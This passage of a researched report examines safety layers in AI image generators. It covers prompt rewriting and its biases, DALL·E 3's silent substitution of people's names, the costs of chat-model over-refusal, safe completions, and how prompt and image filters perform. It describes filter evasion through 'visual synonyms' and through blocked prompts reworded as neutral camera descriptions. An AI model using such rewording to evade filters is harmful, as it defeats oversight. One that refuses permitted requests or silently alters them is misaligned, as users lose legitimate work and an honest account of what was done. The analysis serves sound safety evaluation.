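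Wan and colleagues scored each picture on whether it correctly showed the presence or absence of seven racial groups. DALL·E 3 scored 64.9% with no added instruction, and 56.6% or 56.4% with one, depending on the wording. Stable Diffusion's score fell less, from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%. The test probably understates the effect on DALL·E 3. OpenAI's API rewrote every prompt, and developers could not disable this, according to documentation quoted in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The prompts with no added instruction may therefore have already contained some added variety.

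Varying the race and sex of people can make an output inaccurate, because users don't always leave those details out for lack of a preference. Any race or sex will do for "a doctor", but a user who asks for "the founding fathers" doesn't specify them because they are historical facts. Removing a rule that adds variety fixes the second request, but doctors then go back to whatever race and sex the generator produces by default.

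To do better, the rewriter needs historical facts. Wan and colleagues had a language model retrieve facts about each event from Wikipedia and add them to the prompt alongside the request for diversity. DALL·E 3's score rose to 68.6% or 69.5%, higher than with no request for diversity. So much of the conflict comes from rewriters lacking the relevant facts. Some of it will remain, because many requests fall between the two examples. "A medieval merchant" limits the plausible answers without settling on one, and sources on who lived where are often incomplete.

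OpenAI measured both variety and historical accuracy when it replaced DALL·E 3 with 4o image generation in March 2025. The score on its historical accuracy test rose from 92% to 97%. The developer and blogger Simon Willison thought this test "feels inspired by Gemini's embarrassing early missteps". The male share of individuals whose gender was unspecified fell from 86% to 79%, and the share of prompts that produced more than one race in twenty attempts rose from 52% to 85%. Both variety and accuracy therefore improved, though the accuracy test contained only clear cases. OpenAI expects the model to draw a historically false picture if a user explicitly asks for one.

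Variety improved unevenly from DALL·E 3 to 4o. Black people went from 0% to 19% of unspecified individuals, but East Asian people fell from 7% to 2%, and neither model drew anyone whom the test classed as Southeast Asian. Gender was already closer to balanced in requests for groups, where men made up 61% of the people drawn by DALL·E 3 and 56% of those drawn by 4o.

These figures also raise a doubt about how much DALL·E 3's rewriting had achieved. OpenAI tested the version that a chat model calls, so ChatGPT was presumably still rewriting prompts, yet the people in the results were overwhelmingly white and male. In 2023, OpenAI had described the people DALL·E 3 generated by default as disproportionately female. The discrepancy is most likely due to the prompts, since the 2025 test included occupations such as doctor and the 2023 trial reflected whatever early users had asked for. A "default"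 depends on the generator, the rewriter and the tester's prompts, and a single percentage is hard to interpret unless all three are known. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 contains no demographic figures, and neither does the card for Images 2.5.

### Who can see the rewritten prompt or switch it off

OpenAI still rewrites prompts. According to its developer documentation, as of November 2026, a chat model that calls the image generator will "automatically revise your prompt for improved performance". In OpenAI's example, the prompt asks for a cat hugging an otter, and the chat model adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming. Developers can read the result in a field called "revised_prompt", but none of the listed options turns the rewriting off. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide also describes how developers can send a prompt directly to the generator,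 without a chat model in between.

Google gives developers more control. According to Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, rewriting is on by default for the Imagen image models, but developers can turn it off with one setting. Google warns that turning it off may make the images worse and less faithful to the prompt. Developers get the rewritten text back only if their original prompt has fewer than 30 words, so they can't check how the rewriter changed a longer one. Google's web console also has a "Help me write" button that shows the expanded prompt in a box, where the user can edit it before generating anything.

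| System | Can the user or developer see the new prompt? | Can they switch rewriting off? |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 through Microsoft (retired March 2026) | Yes, in the API | No |
| OpenAI's image models through a chat model (November 2026) | Yes, in the API | No listed option |
| Google's Imagen (June 2026) | Yes, for prompts under 30 words | Yes |
| Google's Veo (August 2025) | Yes, for prompts under 30 words | Yes |

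The table mostly concerns developers. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who use the ordinary web versions of commercial generators typically can't see the rewritten prompt or turn off the rewriting.

The stated purpose of rewriting has changed too. For DALL·E 3, Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page described it as a way to improve safety and quality, with guidance meant to reduce requests for public figures, copyrighted characters and violent or sexual material. OpenAI's current documentation mentions only performance, and its card for Images 2.5 lists refusals and blocking as the safety layers. This is probably partly because OpenAI now allows many pictures of adult public figures, so it has less need to remove their names. The thinking mode of Images 2.0 still rewrites some harmful requests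 into safe ones.

### Research on rewriters since 2025

Several research groups now train a rewriter instead of writing instructions for one. They use reinforcement learning, a standard method for chatbots in which a model tries many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *PromptEnhancer* (2025) trains a rewriter that reasons step by step before it writes. Its test prompts include "The large ball broke the table because it was made of metal", so the rewriter must work out what "it" refers to. *POET* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to bring people's short prompts closer to the long captions that generators work best with. *PromptRL* (2026) trains the rewriter and the generator together, so that each adapts to the other.

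Reasoning can also lead a rewriter to overrule the user. *Maestro* (2025), which describes a system that repeatedly revises a prompt after examining the generated image, reports that a language model may decide a fantastical request is illogical and "fix" it. The paper calls this semantic drift, and it can grow because each revision builds on the one before. The system therefore checks revised prompts against the original request.

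Other researchers use rewriting specifically for safety. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025) describes a system that rewrites an unsafe prompt and uses the new version only if it passes a second safety check. In *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a model checks both the prompt and the finished picture, and changes the prompt only if the picture is unsafe. This should leave more harmless requests alone, but the system has to generate a picture that it may throw away. Both systems aim to preserve what the user wanted, which is hard. *OVERT* (2025), a test of whether image generators refuse too much, found that replacing sensitive words often changes what a prompt means.

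In *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, Peinl (2025) had language models modify prompts for three openly released generators and found that the pictures became significantly more varied and less biased. The method worked best with less advanced generators. It was limited in depicting disability, and it sometimes departed from what the user wanted when the prompt was elaborate.

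Urman and colleagues found that commercial rewriters add bias. They wrote 280 prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", and submitted them to DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They then translated each prompt and added a place, for example "a living room in Italy" in Italian, for 31 combinations of language and place. To measure how much the place changed the rewriting, they calculated:

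markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

Here e₀ is a list of numbers representing the meaning of the rewritten prompt with no place, e₁ is the same for the version with a place, and cos measures how similar the two lists are. Two rewrites with identical meanings score 0. A higher score isn't necessarily bad, since a living room in Japan should look different from one in Canada. The concern is that some places may change the text much more than others. Urman and colleagues found that the United States changed it least and non-Western places far more.

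They also measured whether the rewriter kept reusing the same words for a place. Their score averages the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to that place and the share of the 280 prompts that contain at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If a rewriter adds lanterns to a living room, a police station and a job interview in the same country, the second share will be high. Non-Western places tended to get narrow vocabularies that matched familiar stereotypes.

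The researchers tested whether the rewriting caused stereotypes in the pictures by giving the original and rewritten prompts to two generators that have no rewriter of their own, with every other setting kept the same. The rewritten prompts led to more stereotyped pictures. This is strong evidence that the rewriting caused the stereotypes, although the experiment used only GPT-Image's rewrites and English prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India.

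The two studies are compatible. Peinl used rewriting to add variety to neutral prompts and measured whether the people in the images became more varied. Urman and colleagues tested companies' general-purpose rewriters on prompts that named a place. A language model can add variety to images of doctors and still describe every room in India with the same few objects. It has its own defaults, so a developer who uses it to correct the generator's defaults has to test both sets.

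### Silent changes and open refusals

Most rewriting doesn't deceive users, because a person who types "a doctor" expects the system to choose the clothes and the lighting, much as an illustrator would. Rewriting becomes a problem of honesty when the system changes something the user specified and presents the picture as what they asked for.

The leaked DALL·E 3 instructions told ChatGPT to replace people's names silently, even when the user had asked for the prompt to stay unchanged. An OpenAI employee had suggested adding a sentence that told the rewriter to add no detail and use the prompt "AS-IS", according to *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In another thread, *Why does the image generating API with DALL-E3 censor and replace names?*, a developer reported adding such a sentence to a request for a portrait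 of Albert Einstein, but the API still changed Einstein's name to "scientist". The API returned the rewritten prompt, so the developer could find out why the portrait looked wrong. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* called this rewriting "a stealth moderation system".

One argument for not telling users that their prompt was rewritten is that they get a picture instead of nothing, and many will be happy with an unnamed politician in a floral shirt. Another is that an explanation might teach people how to get round the rule. This second argument is weak for names, because anyone who asks for Kim Jong-un and gets a stranger can see that something has blocked the request. Users who don't know what the right picture looks like are the most likely to be misled, such as a child who asks for a portrait of a lesser-known scientist for a school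 project.

An open refusal gives the user less than a silent rewrite, but it shows them that a rule exists, so they can object to it, rephrase the request or go elsewhere. Silent rewriting also makes faults harder for outsiders to diagnose. In the Gemini case, people could see that the pictures were wrong but couldn't tell whether a rewriter was responsible, even after Google's explanation.

Instead of silently altering a request or refusing it, a chat model can draw the altered picture and mention the change, as in, "I can't draw Kim Jong-un, so this is an invented leader." Under the leaked rules, ChatGPT had to do part of this for artists' names by saying that it couldn't refer to the artist, but without mentioning the policy. When a change is hard to explain in one sentence, the product could show the rewritten prompt beside the picture. OpenAI already returns that text to developers,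 so showing it to everyone else would need little more than an interface change.

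## Refusing or redirecting a request before the picture is made

Besides rewriting a request, the chat model can decline to call the generator, ask a question or offer to draw something else. Developers already train chat models to turn down certain written requests, so this is the most direct way to reuse chatbot alignment in an image product. When OpenAI launched 4o image generation in March 2025, it described the chat model as "a first line of defense" and attributed the model's refusals to its existing safety training.

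Refusing is harder for pictures than for text, though, because a chatbot can leave out a detail as it writes, while a model screening an image request has to predict a picture that doesn't exist yet. "A knight after the battle" could produce a tired man on a horse or an open wound, and whether the rules allow the picture often depends on which. For 4o, OpenAI generally allowed violence in artistic or fictional contexts but tried to prevent photorealistic, graphic violence in some others. A chat model that has only the request must guess how graphic the picture will be, ask the user, or let the request through and rely on the output filter.

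### What refusals added to the filters

To measure how much the chat model's refusals helped, OpenAI took thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to break the system's rules, and ran them once with the filters alone and once with chat-model refusals as well. It scored separately whether the system avoided producing pictures that violate policy and whether it avoided refusing requests that policy allows. OpenAI repeated the test with conversations written by a model and with prompts meant to resemble real use.

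| Test prompts | Safe results, filters alone → with refusals | No wrongful refusal, filters alone → with refusals | Wrongful refusals per unsafe image prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers, all topics | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% | about 5 |
| Human testers, violent, abusive or hateful imagery | 91.4% → 95.2% | 91.7% → 79.5% | about 3 |
| Human testers, erotic imagery | 97.1% → 97.9% | 91.2% → 88.4% | about 3.5 |
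| Model-written, all topics | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% | about 11 |
| Realistic prompts | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% | about 1 |

The last column divides the rise in wrongful refusals by the fall in unsafe results. For the human testers' prompts, that is 8.5 percentage points divided by 1.6. Refusals removed more than a third of the unsafe results that had got past the filters, but they more than doubled the rate of wrongful refusals, from 5.9% to 14.4%.

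These ratios are rough because OpenAI doesn't state what each percentage is a share of. The ratio of 5 holds if both scores have the same denominator. If one score counts only forbidden requests and the other only allowed ones, the ratio depends on the mix:

wrongful refusals per unsafe image prevented = (8.5 × allowed requests) / (1.6 × forbidden requests)

With 700 forbidden requests and 300 allowed ones, the chat model's refusals would prevent about 11 unsafe images and wrongly turn away about 26 allowed requests, or 2.3 wrongful refusals for each unsafe image prevented. With 300 forbidden requests and 700 allowed ones, that ratio would be 12.4.

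Whether that trade is good depends on what the pictures were, but the scores count every violation equally. Losing five harmless pictures of dragon fights seems well worth it to prevent one sexual image of a real person, but not to prevent one slightly too bloody dragon fight. The loss was greatest for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, where one allowed request in five failed if the score counts only allowed requests. The rules for such imagery also depend most on context and on how the picture looks, so a model that judges only the request is likely to err often.

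On realistic prompts, refusals changed both scores by only 0.3 points, so rounding could put the true ratio between the two changes anywhere from about 0.5 to 2. Most people's requests are presumably far from breaking policy, so a cautious chat model mainly hinders those who often work close to the limit, such as horror illustrators. Oddly, almost 7% of results from the realistic set violated policy even with every safeguard on, a higher share than for prompts designed to break the rules. OpenAI describes the set as representative of production, but it drew the examples from its safety categories, so they can hardly be typical of all requests for pictures. The set also contains only text prompts, so it leaves out edits of uploaded photographs.

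OpenAI's later system cards don't repeat this test. They describe more specialised parts that handle refusals before generation, with safety classifiers for Images 2.0 and checks by a language model for Images 2.5. A check written for image policy could in principle be more precise than a chat model's general caution, but neither card gives a rate of wrongful refusals, so outsiders can't tell whether these checks are.

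### The same generator with and without ChatGPT

*OVERT*, an independent comparison, found a larger gap of the same kind when it tested DALL·E 3 through the API and through ChatGPT. The API refused 18.5% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, and ChatGPT refused 51.7%. One of these prompts was for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. For harmful prompts, the share of safe responses (a refusal or a harmless picture) was 67.4% through the API and 82.5% through ChatGPT.

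The researchers wrote the harmful prompts as counterparts of the harmless ones, so both results can be counted per 100 pairs. For every 100 pairs, ChatGPT refused about 33 more harmless prompts and responded safely to about 15 more harmful ones, or about 2.2 extra mistaken refusals for each extra safe response. The prompts were chosen to provoke mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer of these refusals.

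The researchers speculate that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter settings. A cautious chat model in front of the generator would produce much the same pattern, and their test can't distinguish between the two explanations. No one can rerun the test, because OpenAI retired DALL·E 3 in May 2026.

The extra caution was also poorly targeted, so putting a chatbot in front of a generator doesn't guarantee better judgement about pictures. For illegal activities, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts but only 67% of the harmful ones. In one pair the researchers cite, a system refused a video-game scene in which the player plans heroin smuggling routes, but accepted a realistic scene of smugglers doing the same thing in a warehouse. For self-harm, ChatGPT responded safely to 60% of the harmful prompts, compared with 77% for the API.

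### Safe completions

Refusals have similar problems in text. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical details of igniting a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. The model answered in full when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise, but gave a one-line refusal when the same information was requested more bluntly. OpenAI had trained o3 to decide whether to comply or refuse, and that decision depended heavily on how innocent the user sounded.

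The alternative is to train the model on whether its answer is safe. A safe completion serves the permitted part of a request instead of refusing it whole. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, train for this in two stages. They first give a model the written policy together with a request, and record its reasoning and answer. Another model discards the unsafe answers. They then train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to reason about the policy without having it in front of it. The examples teach three kinds of response:

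- a direct answer, when the request is harmless;
- a high-level answer without operational detail, when policy restricts the subject but doesn't rule it out;
- a refusal with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when the model can't safely help even in part.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, with this reward for each answer:

r = h × s

Here h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it complies with the policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer can get a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a good alternative. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a complete but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 gets 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 gets 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 and s = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours the overview. If the scores were added instead, the dangerous answer would get 1, almost as much as the curt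 refusal's 1.1, and a little extra helpfulness could make up for a serious violation.

OpenAI also had to change its policy on wrongdoing. It used to judge a request by whether the user wanted advice or instructions, and now judges it by whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not a usable procedure. If a user states a clear intention to hurt someone, the model should refuse even information it would otherwise give.

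To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned refusals or safe completions. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and four answers to each. Safe completions made answers safer when the user's purpose was unclear and left safety about the same otherwise. Helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. Part of that rise comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal gets the lowest mark and a reply with safety advice gets the next one up.

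The human evaluation is more persuasive because reviewers applied their own judgement instead of OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model, and clearly unsafe answers fell by a third. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model in 30%.

The one small setback was on malicious prompts about illicit activity, where the safe-completion model broke policy slightly more often. Partial answers carry this risk because they give a model more chances to break policy than a one-line refusal does. But safe-completion models' failures were usually less harmful. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of the unsafe answers from GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7%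 for o3, although the two models also differed in many other ways.

OpenAI still uses the method in its chat models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a section on safe completions and another on safe completions for users under 18.

### Which pictures have a permitted part

All of those experiments used text, where a model can make an answer safer by giving less detail. Some pictures can be made safer in the same way. A battle scene can show the aftermath without open wounds, and a diagram of a lock can label its parts without showing how to pick it. Other requests have no part that the model may fulfil. If a user asks for a naked picture of a named actor, a clothed portrait is more a substitute than a partial answer.

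Results for Images 2.5 fit this distinction. OpenAI tested Sunburst, the more precise version of the model, on prompts designed to produce violations, and recorded whether each one led to a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture. Safe pictures resulted from 83.1% of the prompts for violence and gore but only 10.4% of those for sexual content, and filters blocked nearly all the rest of the sexual prompts. The card doesn't explain why the pictures were safe, and some may be safe only because the generator failed to produce what was requested. Still, if redirection depends on finding a safe version close to the original request, one would expect it to work much better for violence than for sex.

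### Standard and thinking modes compared

Images 2.0, released in April 2026, is the best available evidence on safe completions for pictures. OpenAI trained the model to use its thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. In standard mode, the model was more likely to draw what the user asked for. OpenAI tested both modes with prompts designed to produce violations, and had a separate model judge each picture ten times and take the consensus.

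| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violated policy before filtering | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the filters caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating pictures left | 27 (0.87%) | 58 (0.84%) |

OpenAI credits safe completions for the fall in violations from 22.0% to 6.7%. The proportion of violating pictures that would have reached users barely changed, because thinking mode produced violations about 3.3 times less often but the filters missed about 3.2 times as large a share of them. The remaining difference of 0.03 points is well within chance variation, which is about 0.4 points in either direction. If the filters had worked as well in thinking mode as in standard mode, about 18 violating pictures (0.26%) would have been left instead of 58.

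The most likely explanation is that redirection and filtering catch many of the same requests. If a prompt openly asks for gore, the thinking model can easily redirect it and a filter can easily block it. Once redirection has removed such prompts, fewer violations are left for the filters to catch, and they are harder to detect. The check on prompts alone recognised 77% of the violations in standard mode but only 48% in thinking mode, which suggests that the violations that remained in thinking mode came from more innocent-looking requests.

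Errors by the judging model could also produce a floor of this kind. Suppose the judge wrongly labelled about 0.5% of all pictures as violations and the filters correctly let them through. Those pictures would count as missed violations in both modes, however well redirection worked. Judging each picture ten times reduces random mistakes but not consistent disagreement between the judge and the filters about what counts as a violation. OpenAI acknowledges in its Images 2.5 card that its automated labels may contain errors.

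The comparison has other limits. Thinking mode produced so few violations on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The total of 6,944 pictures isn't a whole multiple of 3,112, so some prompts probably count more often than others. Several of the 464 violations may also come from the same prompt, which would make them weaker evidence than 464 separate cases. Thinking mode also adds reasoning and web search, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safe completions. Yuan and colleagues could isolate it in text because they changed only the safety training. OpenAI has published no equivalent experiment for pictures.

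Redirection can still be useful when the final rate doesn't change. The filters caught a violating picture in 21.1% of attempts in standard mode and 5.8% in thinking mode, so far fewer attempts ended in a block and more ended with a picture. A system that produces fewer violations is also less exposed if somebody finds a way past its filters. OpenAI didn't measure whether the redirected pictures were useful to the people who asked, although usefulness is half of what the reward for safe completions is meant to encourage. It also doesn't say whether users are told what thinking mode has changed. If they aren't, a redirected picture has the same honesty problem as a silently rewritten prompt.

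The newer Images 2.5 card doesn't separate the two modes. On its test set, the share of prompts that led to an unsafe picture the filters missed was 1.09% for Sunburst, 1.41% for the faster version, Flare, and 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences is statistically significant. The rate for Images 2.0 was about twice as high as in April, most likely because the prompts were different. A final rate is therefore informative only when compared with others from the same test.

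### Calling the generator directly

Outside developers who send prompts straight to the generator skip the chat model's refusals. OpenAI recommends this route for anyone who needs a single picture from a single prompt, and it costs less because going through a chat model adds a charge for that model's text. Developers therefore have a reason to bypass the chat model even if they aren't trying to avoid its refusals.

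OpenAI still filters every prompt and picture on the direct route. When it first offered the 4o generator to developers, it said the guardrails were the same as ChatGPT's, though developers could loosen the filtering by changing the "moderation" setting from "auto" to "low". That setting still exists. Judging by the filters-only half of the March 2025 test, which is probably the closest guide, direct access to the 4o generator at the standard setting meant somewhat more unsafe pictures and far fewer wrongful refusals of borderline requests.

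More importantly, when a filter blocks a direct request, the developer's program receives an error code, "moderation_blocked", instead of a conversational reply. The error may also include whether the block came from the input or the finished picture, and a broad category such as harassment or violence. OpenAI withholds the filters' detailed labels and scores, and advises developers to keep the main message to users generic.

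Its sample program shows how much of the chat model's work then falls to the developer. The example request is for a poster humiliating a coworker with insulting captions. A chat model could ask what had happened at work, or suggest a poster that teases the coworker kindly. The sample program instead looks up the category and prints a fixed sentence advising the user to remove abusive language and focus on neutral visual details. A developer who wants a better response has to write it or put a chat model back in front of the image model.

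## Filters on prompts, images and video frames

A filter can let through something the rules forbid, or block something they allow. Recall is the share of violating items that a filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged items that actually break the rules. Most filters produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which an item counts as a violation. Moving the threshold to raise one measure usually lowers the other. People make billions of images a week with OpenAI's products, so even a filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would withhold millions of them.

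### Blocklists and prompt classifiers

A blocklist stops any prompt that contains a listed word or name. It takes almost no computation to run, and a developer can add a name within minutes of discovering a problem. But people can describe the same picture in many ways. Testers of an early version of DALL·E 3 got past the text filters with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, such as "red liquid" for blood.

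A prompt classifier learns from examples, so it can catch wording that appears on no list, but it judges only the text. Cao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation*, tested this limitation using an openly released video generator and a language model as the prompt filter. The filter blocked 366 of 374 unsafe prompts and none of 225 harmless ones. The researchers then had the same model reword the blocked prompts as neutral descriptions of what a camera would record, and 154 of the 366 got through within eight attempts. These prompts still produced an average of 15 harmful frames in an 81-frame clip, compared with 46 for the unsafe prompts in their original wording.

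The filter did much worse on requests that never named the harm. It blocked 21.8% of those written with an unsafe intention and almost the same share (20.8%) of plainly harmless requests about risky subjects. Harmful frames appeared in 23.8% of the clips made from plainly harmless requests. A prompt filter could have prevented these frames only by blocking harmless requests.

### DALL·E 3's classifier for sexual imagery

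Developers therefore check the picture as well. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI built a classifier for "racy" images. CLIP, an existing model, turned each picture into numbers that represent its content, and a small new model turned those numbers into a score. Only the small model had to be trained, which took a great many labelled pictures.

OpenAI first took the labels from the prompts. If a text filter flagged a prompt as unsafe, every picture made from it was labelled racy. This trained the classifier on wrong labels, because unsafe prompts often produced harmless pictures. To correct the labels, OpenAI ran the pictures through a commercial Microsoft service that scores how racy an image is. The service's yes-or-no results were unreliable, so staff checked a sample of 1,024 pictures by hand and used them to choose a better threshold for relabelling the rest.

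The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. OpenAI took 100,000 harmless pictures and pasted a racy picture over a fifth of each one. It also made a second version of each with a harmless image pasted in the same place, so that the classifier wouldn't learn to treat any pasted rectangle as racy.

Finally, the classifier had been examining only the central square of each picture. OpenAI had it examine three overlapping squares instead and keep the highest score. It tested the changes on 64 difficult images, all of them racy:

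| Version of the classifier | Caught, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| Labels taken mostly from prompts | 1 (1.6%) |
| Better training settings | 7 (10.9%) |
| Cleaned labels | 24 (37.5%) |
| More cleaned data | 31 (48.4%) |
| Pasted regions | 41 (64.1%) |
| Three squares instead of one | 50 (78.1%) |

Each row includes the changes above it. Cleaning the labels produced the largest single gain. Examining three squares helped little until the classifier was good. With the original version, it raised the number caught from one to two. On a broader test set, the share of harmless images wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4% while recall stayed at about 88%, so the improvement did not come from flagging everything. If OpenAI chose the changes based on results for these 64 images, the classifier would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

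### Filters that read a written policy

A classifier of this kind learns its rule from its training labels, so a developer who changes the rule has to relabel the pictures and train again. Newer filters are multimodal models, which take in both pictures and text, so the developer can give them the written policy along with the picture. OpenAI's current output filter is of this type. The company says little about how it built the filter, but several openly released filters show how the method works.

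Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, trained an image filter that returns a rating, a category and a written reason. To make it follow the policy it was given rather than a memorised one, they took pictures that people had labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to allow that category, and changed the label to safe. On the researchers' own test set, the larger version caught 91.4% of the unsafe pictures, with a precision of 88.0%, while OpenAI's public moderation model caught 45.2%.

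Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a smaller filter that answers whether a picture violates a given policy. Developers use the probabilities behind its answer, which in simplified form give:

score = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)]

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the score is 0.75. A children's app with a threshold of 0.5 would block the picture, and a film studio with a threshold of 0.8 would allow it. In Google's own tests, precision and recall were 87.6% and 89.7% for sexual content, 95.6% and 91.9% for dangerous content, and 80.3% and 90.4% for violence.

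A filter can recognise nudity well and still ignore a policy that allows it in medical teaching. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by pairing each of 265 images with an average of about seven and a half policies. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. The paper also measured how often a filter got both answers right when two policies required opposite decisions about the same image.

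| Filter | Accuracy | Both opposite decisions right | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2 | 50.8% | 4.5% | 0.13 s |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | not measured | not measured |

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) presents SafeGuard-VL, a filter that takes a written policy as input. It scored only 53.4% on a test made deliberately hard by concentrating on images near a policy's boundary. Even so, the filter evidently doesn't always apply the policy it is given.

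Song and colleagues got their better result by training the model on pairs of policies, one that blocked a given image and one that allowed it. They penalised the model unless it gave the image a higher "unsafe" score under the policy that blocked it. Part of the advantage came from the model's familiarity with the kinds of policy it had trained on. On other kinds, its accuracy was 69.9%, below Gemini's 78.3%. Training it to write out its reasoning before deciding made it slower and less accurate, although reasoning helped some general-purpose models in the same test.

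### Why scores from different tests don't compare

ShieldGemma 2's results also show how much a score depends on the test. A common summary is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For sexual content, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 88.6 on test images that Google generated. It scored 64.2 on images from *UnsafeBench* (2024), a public collection of 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures, even after Google relabelled them to match its own policy. LlavaGuard's precision also fell, from 88.0% on its creators' test to 67.2% on Google's test for sexual content.

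A developer who quotes 95% does not necessarily have a better filter than one who quotes 90%, because policies differ and some images are harder to classify than others. *UnsafeBench* found that image classifiers were less effective on AI-generated pictures because these differ from real ones in quality, style and layout. The same filter also has lower precision when violations are rarer. OpenAI's own figures should be compared with similar care, since its rates for Images 2.0 differed between April and September 2026.

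### How much a second filter adds

The tests of Images 2.0 make it possible to calculate how well two filters complement each other. In standard mode, 685 pictures violated policy, and OpenAI recorded which of them each filter would have caught. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Prompt filter caught it | Prompt filter missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filter caught it | 469 | 129 | 598 |
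| Image filter missed it | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image filter caught 87.3% of the violations, the prompt filter 77.2%, and the two together 96.1%. If their mistakes had been independent, the share that both missed would have been the product of the two miss rates:

0.127 × 0.228 = 0.029

If the two filters had missed pictures independently of each other, together they would have caught 97.1%, and about 20 pictures would have escaped instead of 27. The prompt filter caught 78% of the pictures that the image filter caught, but only 69% of those it missed. This suggests that the filters tend to miss some of the same pictures, perhaps because a borderline picture often comes from a borderline prompt, or because both filters were trained on similar examples.

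The effect is small and somewhat uncertain. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty, and in thinking mode the combined result was close to that expected from independent filters (87.5% against 88.0%). The overlap was greater in the first Sora. OpenAI reported that its input checks stopped 97.25% of violating samples for nudity and suggestive content, and that adding output checks raised this only to 97.59%. With about 200 samples, that is a difference of roughly one. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of separately tested filters can therefore badly overestimate how safe the combination is.

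OpenAI also doesn't report how many pictures the Images 2.0 filters would have wrongly blocked in the test, which included 2,427 that did not violate policy.

### Images 2.5 by category

The Sunburst version of Images 2.5 let through slightly fewer unsafe pictures than Images 2.0 on the same prompts, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI compared them with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the two systems had different outcomes. There were few such prompts because unsafe pictures were so rare.

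The results for individual categories are more informative about the filters. The last column below is the number of blocked prompts divided by the number that were either blocked or led to an unsafe picture.

| Category (Sunburst) | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown | Share blocked when the outcome wasn't a safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99.4% |
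| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 95.2% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 93.8% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78.1% |

Sexual content and hate have similar final rates for different reasons. Most hate prompts led to a safe picture, so there was little to filter, but safety depended almost entirely on the filters for sexual prompts. If the last column were 95% for both, users would have seen unsafe pictures from about 4.5% of the sexual prompts and 0.6% of the hate prompts. A developer with limited time should therefore worry more about its sexual-content filter.

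The filters performed worst on wrongdoing, plausibly because the harm often depends on how somebody uses the picture, as with a realistic parking permit. The last column may overstate the filters' performance in every category, because some blocked prompts might have led to safe pictures.

OpenAI improved its handling of hate prompts. Blocks fell from 16.9% with Images 2.0 to 11.9%, the share of safe pictures rose by the same five points, and the share of unsafe pictures stayed at 0.36%. Extremism prompts produced no unsafe pictures, but the percentages for that category are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. A system that produced unsafe pictures for 5% of prompts would still produce none in 39 about 14% of the time.

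### Sampling frames and transcribing sound

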